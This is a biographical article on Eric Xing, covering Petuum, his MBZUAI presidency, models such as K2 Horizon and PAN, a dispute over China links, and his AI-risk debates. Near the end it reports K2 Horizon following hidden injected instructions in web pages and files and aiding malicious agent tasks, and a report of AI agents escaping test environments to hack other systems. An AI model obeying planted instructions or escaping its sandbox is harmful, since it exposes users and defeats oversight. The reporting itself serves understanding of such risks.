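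Petuum's early products included an operating system for AI programs and, according to Singapore Management University (2017), software that used medical records to suggest diagnoses and treatments. The company then moved toward heavy industry. Its best-documented customer is the Mexican cement company Cemex, which signed a global agreement for Petuum's Industrial AI Autopilot in March 2019. The software forecasts conditions in equipment such as the kiln and recommends settings. It can also control the equipment directly in a supervised mode, which Manufacturing AUTOMATION compared to cruise control because the operator can switch it off at any time.

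Petuum said that Cemex had already run selected plants under AI control in 2018. A Cemex manager quoted by Global Cement expected improvements of "up to 7%" in yield and energy use. This was a customer's forecast at the time of the deal, and independent measurements don't seem to be public. Seven Petuum employees also presented the system at a climate change workshop in a paper titled *Autopilot of Cement Plants for Reduction of Fuel Consumption and Emissions*, noting that cement manufacturing produces about 5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. By May 2020 the company was selling its industrial software as Optimum and advertising visual inspection and "soft sensors", which estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly.

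The World Economic Forum named Petuum a Technology Pioneer in 2018, a label it gives to promising young companies. Xing won a Carnegie Science Award in 2019 for his work as a startup entrepreneur. Both honors recognize the business and its promise, so they are not evidence of how well its products worked.

Xing also founded CASL (Composable, Automatic and Scalable ML), a project that brought together open-source tools for building and running machine learning systems. Pollux is available through CASL as an open-source program called AdaptDL. MBZUAI's biography of Xing uses promotional language to describe CASL's aim, which it gives as standardizing "the first truly commercial and versatile AI operating system".

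### After Xing stepped back

Xing stopped being Petuum's chief executive between 2018 and November 2020, before taking office as president of MBZUAI in January 2021. The company doesn't seem to have announced a date, but MBZUAI's appointment notice lists Xing as Petuum's founder, chairman and chief scientist, not its chief executive. The Milken Institute still listed Xing as chairman and chief scientist in 2023.

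Aurick Qiao, the lead author of Pollux, had become chief executive by 2022. Qiao had been Petuum's director of AI operating systems while still a doctoral student, and became chief executive after finishing at Carnegie Mellon, according to The Org's *Aurick Qiao*. It is unclear whether anyone else held the post in between. Qiao has since left for the data company Snowflake, and is described in Snowflake's *Aurick Qiao* as "former CEO of Petuum". Ho has joined MBZUAI as an assistant professor, though bepress' *About Qirong Ho* also lists Ho as Petuum's chief technology officer.

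There is no clear public record of whether Petuum has been sold or closed, who runs it now, or whether Cemex still uses its software. Simplify, a jobs directory, describes it as a business with 11 to 50 employees that builds language models for other companies and has links to CASL and to LLM360, an open language model project. Craft.co's *Petuum* marks the company as active but still names Qiao as chief executive, so its information is out of date. A more recent World Economic Forum biography of Xing mentions a later company, GenBio AI, and leaves Petuum out of its opening list of posts.

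## President of MBZUAI, from 2021

The United Arab Emirates opened MBZUAI in October 2019 as a graduate university devoted to AI. Its interim president was Michael Brady, an emeritus professor at Oxford (Times Higher Education, *UAE claims world first with AI-focused university*, 2019). MBZUAI (2020) named Xing as Brady's successor on November 29, 2020. Xing took office in January 2021, when the first students started, and kept a professorship at Carnegie Mellon.

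The university is public and "state-funded", according to Goldman (2025), in *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*. A government minister, Sultan Al Jaber, chaired its board of trustees when Xing was appointed. Xing told Goldman that the university was like "Bell Labs plus a university", referring to the American telephone company's research laboratory. He also called it an "ambassador center" for American-style research, which makes his job partly diplomatic.

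The university has grown quickly under Xing:

| Intake | New students | New programs |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | About 90 | Master's degrees and doctorates in computer vision, machine learning and language processing |
| Fall 2025 | 403 | First undergraduate class; master's degrees in applied AI and in statistics and data science |
| Fall 2026 | More than 400 | Computational biology; human-computer interaction |

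The 2025 figure comes from MBZUAI's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence welcomes 400 students* (2025). By August 2026 total enrollment was above 900, according to MBZUAI (2026), and the number of doctoral subjects had grown from the original three to eight. A Chinese-language press release, *阿布扎比人工智能大学开启新学年* (2026), puts the faculty at 140. That total may include people who work mainly elsewhere, because 11 of the 24 newest members are affiliated, adjunct or visiting. MBZUAI also says it ranks tenth worldwide in its fields on CSRankings, which counts papers at selected conferences and so doesn't measure teaching.

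Outside the university, Xing co-founded GenBio AI in 2024. The company builds models of biology at different levels, including DNA, proteins and cells. It aims to connect them into a "digital organism" on which researchers could test a drug or a genetic change before trying it in the laboratory.

### From Jais to PAN

Most of the university's best-known systems are foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The first to attract wide attention was Jais, an Arabic and English language model that the university released in 2023 with the chip company Cerebras and with Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. The web has relatively little good Arabic text, so the developers trained Jais on a mixture of Arabic, English and computer code. Versions had up to 30 billion parameters, according to *Jais 3* (2026).

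Later in 2023, MBZUAI, Petuum and Cerebras started LLM360, a project that set a standard for releasing language models. Many "open" models are only open-weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. A fully open release adds the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions, so researchers can find out when in training a model picked up an ability, or whether test questions were in its training data.

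In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and claimed that it matched much larger models in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this within days. They found that many of the test problems were also in the training data. K2 Think had also been given several attempts at each problem, with another model helping to plan and choose the answer, while its rivals had one attempt, some of them in weaker settings. When the ETH researchers ran the comparison themselves, K2 Think performed competently but not as well as the larger models. They could detect the overlap because the training data was public, which supports Xing's case for openness. However, K2 Think wasn't fully open, since it was built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose original training data is private.

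PAN, introduced in November 2025, is a world model. It predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions, so that plans can be tested in simulation. PAN turns visual input into an internal description of the scene, takes an instruction such as "turn left", predicts the next description, and converts that into video. It then repeats the process from the new description.

Xing had complained to Goldman a few months earlier that people were "building pretty video generators and calling them world models". One of Xing's tests is to ask for a 360-degree turn and check whether the original view comes back. A system that only produces plausible frames may show a different room. Xing spent months writing a paper on what world models should do instead, so this work is more clearly Xing's own research than most of the university's models are. Even after PAN, Xing called world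 models "very primitive", according to MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos* (2026).

### K2 Horizon

The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which MBZUAI launched in May 2025, builds PAN and the K2 language models. On September 3, 2026, it released K2 Horizon, six models ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The smallest is meant for devices such as smartwatches and the largest for servers.

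The largest is a "mixture of experts". In most of its layers it has 192 specialized blocks and uses only eight of them, plus one shared block, for each token (a word or piece of a word). This means that only about 23 billion of its parameters are active at a time, which makes it much cheaper to run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical paper published in November, describes its training:

1. The model learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of text and code, much of it written by other models.
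2. It trained on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, while the length of text it could handle at once rose to 512,000 tokens.
3. Five copies practiced different skills, such as search and tool use. An automatic checker scored each attempt, and training reinforced what had worked.
4. The developers merged the parameters of the five copies into one model, looked for remaining weaknesses, and trained it on worked examples to fix them.

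The results are good for an open model but uneven. These are some of the scores for the largest model, with GLM-5.2, a leading open-weights model with twice as many parameters, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for comparison:

| Test | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step tasks with software tools (Toolathlon-Verified) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
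| Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 16.9 |
| Holding back instead of answering wrongly (AA-Omniscience) | 74.7 | 73.7 | 60.6 |

K2 Horizon came first on two tests and second on eight more against four open-weights models. The closed models in the comparison weren't the strongest available. The main results leave out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as K2 Horizon.

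The smaller models' results are more mixed. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 72.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.8% for the slightly larger Qwen3.5 9B. But the 32-billion-parameter model scored well below Qwen3.8 27B on almost every test, including Terminal-Bench (62.6 against 79.8), so the institute's claim to be at the top "in every size class" is too strong.

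K2 Horizon's main selling point was openness. Xing told Reuters that the goal was a "reference point for what a truly open model release can look like" (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). Cornelißen tried the links the next day and found that the weights were available but the promised datasets weren't (*K2 Horizon*, 2026). The largest model's page still listed its intermediate versions, data and training code as forthcoming.

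The institute has since fixed most of this. *K2-Horizon* links to 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, 380 intermediate versions and 17 code repositories. For the later stages, the institute has released the programs that made the data instead of the data itself. Other companies' models, mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, generated the examples for the final stage. Rerunning those programs will produce similar examples but not the same ones, so an exact reproduction isn't possible from what the institute lists.

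*Jais 3* adapted all six K2 Horizon models to Arabic and raised their average scores on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points. To stop the models from forgetting their other skills, its developers mixed in K2 Horizon's own mid-training data. They had access to it because they work at the same institute, but an outside team building on K2 Horizon would have to regenerate that data first. Jais 3 is less open than the models it is based on because it comes with only samples of its training data.

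Xing's role in K2 Horizon was leadership. The paper credits him and Zhengzhong Liu with "Concept, Design, and Leadership", and lists dozens of other people for the data, training and testing. Xing had long experience with large-scale training from Petuum, but there is no sign that he designed the new components himself.

### The dispute over links with China

MBZUAI uses advanced American chips that the United States bars companies from selling to China. In August 2024 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published an article arguing that American technology could reach China through the university. The article cited Chinese awards and affiliations held by Xing and several trustees and advisers.

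Xing replied in a letter that took the claims one by one:

| Jamestown's claim | Xing's reply |
|---|---|
| Xing was named a "Zhongguancun Overseas Strategic Scientist" in 2017 | It was a one-time honor at an event in Silicon Valley, with no pay or obligations, and other Chinese American scholars received it too |
| The trustee Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor, had links to groups affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party's influence network | Lee has many international roles, and the article didn't explain how these links affected the university |
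| The computer scientist Andrew Yao had received a Chinese government award | The award dated from 2005, and Yao had had no involvement with MBZUAI since 2020 |
| Min Wanli, named to an advisory board, had several Chinese affiliations | The university had no record of Min attending a meeting and had ended the appointment |
| The university had chips banned for export to China | It bought them legally, controls access to them and complies with American rules |
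| American government money supported Xing's research | The money was for work at Carnegie Mellon, and Xing had disclosed both jobs |

Xing called the article "guilt-by-association". This is a fair criticism of its points about the awards and board seats, since an old honor is very weak evidence that anyone passed on technology. His letter is less convincing about the chips, because he gave assurances about the university's controls but no details that an outsider could check. He also wrote that the university's work was open source, which doesn't address the concern about who uses the chips.

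The second article made a stronger case because it was about research instead of honors. *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists* (Yu, 2024) listed papers that MBZUAI researchers had written with scientists at Chinese military institutions, including the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences. Other papers had coauthors at the "Seven Sons", seven universities with close ties to China's defense industry. One MBZUAI professor, Mohsen Guizani, had written at least 167 papers with researchers at Chinese institutions, 31 of them with people from military-linked universities. The subjects included the security of 5G messaging and of networked devices.

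These papers show that the collaboration went well beyond a few old awards, but not that Chinese military scientists used the university's chips. Yu called it "plausible" that the chips had contributed to such research, but gave no example and acknowledged that much of the work was theoretical. Several of the institutions are on the American government's Entity List, which restricts exports to them but doesn't forbid coauthoring published papers with their staff. Some of the papers also had coauthors at American, British or Canadian universities.

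Jamestown published Xing's letter in full. The letter came before the second article, and in it Xing doesn't discuss joint work with military scientists, although he promises a later response to claims about "a Tunisian American colleague". Yu's article contains no comment from the university on the joint papers.

### Risk, regulation and open models

Xing has been one of the more outspoken critics of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. In *The RenAIssance*, a 2023 World Economic Forum essay, he called the idea closer to science fiction than to science and accused "AI doomers" of making governments panic. The essay appeared soon after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

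Its main argument is that people extrapolate too far when they assume that chatbots will become generally intelligent, then superintelligent, and then hostile. Xing compared this to concluding that a bicycle will eventually fly because hard training and a motor make it go faster. He argued that each step toward hostile superintelligence would need its own breakthrough, and that physical limits and energy costs eventually slow every technology down.

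Xing is right that these are separate steps and that an argument for one isn't an argument for the next. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because engineers know what flight requires and so know that a bicycle can't fly, while nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence. Xing also complains in the essay that there are no clear metrics for AI "transcending" human intelligence. If so, it is also hard to be confident that current methods can't get there.

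The essay also claims that the regulation then being proposed was "designed to undermine the open-source AI community" and protect the profits of large companies. Costly rules could plausibly have this effect, since a large company can afford compliance staff and a volunteer project usually can't. But Xing offered no evidence that this was the purpose, and many supporters of regulation had nothing to gain from it commercially. One was Stuart Russell, an adviser on Xing's Berkeley doctorate, who signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

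By 2025 Xing was putting more weight on the benefits of openness. He told Goldman that open models put pressure on closed ones, and that without them fewer people could build with the technology or understand it. He also thought they helped countries other than the United States and China. As the head of an Emirati university he had an interest in that view, but it isn't wrong.

Xing's fullest public debate of these views was at Davos on January 20, 2026, on a panel with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), Bengio agreed that today's open models do more good than harm, but disagreed about later ones. He asked whether a biologist who found the DNA sequence of a virus that could kill half the planet should publish it, and argued that an AI able to produce such sequences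 shouldn't be available to everyone either. He preferred a few powerful systems under shared international control, so that no single government or company was in charge.

Xing answered that knowledge alone isn't enough to do harm. The idea behind a nuclear bomb is public, but building one still takes materials and laboratories, which governments have spent generations learning to control. AI faces another checkpoint because it is software and has to get out of the computer before it can do physical damage. Bengio objected that people could carry out the physical steps for it, and eventually robots could. Xing replied that people face checkpoints too.

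Harari had already argued that an AI could take over a large part of finance without hands, or even much understanding of the world, because finance is "purely informational". He added that social media algorithms had done great damage within a few years despite being very simple. Xing didn't really answer this. The checkpoint argument works much better for bombs and viruses than for harm that takes place entirely inside computers.

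There is evidence on both sides. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Xing would predict this, since laboratory work takes practical skill as well as information. The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists or newer models. On the other side, Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, a kind of harm that needs no physical step.

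K2 Horizon's own safety tests also give some reason for concern. As a chatbot, the largest model refused nearly all openly harmful requests. It did much worse as an agent with access to files, code and a browser, giving usable help on about 42% of 254 malicious tasks. When the researchers hid harmful instructions in material such as web pages and files, it did so on 25 of 40 tasks. *K2-Horizon* recommends that a person approve important actions and that users restrict what the model can do on a computer. Users have to supply these checkpoints themselves, and the institute can't require anyone who downloads the model to do so. The tests didn't cover biological weapons, so they can't help settle the disagreement over Bengio's virus.

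Xing also argued at Davos that keeping a model closed doesn't stop people from misusing it. This is only partly true. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off an account, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Openness also has safety benefits, because outsiders can study the model and find faults that its developers missed. Whether those benefits outweigh the loss of control probably depends on how dangerous the model is, which is close to Bengio's position.

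Xing was more conciliatory at Davos than in the 2023 essay. He asked Bengio whether the answer was to measure the risks carefully instead of stopping, and agreed when Bengio called for continuous measurement along with technical and social safeguards. He also said that AI systems couldn't yet divide work among themselves, which Harari called "wonderful news". Eight months later, K2 Horizon's training included examples of a model delegating tasks to other agents.
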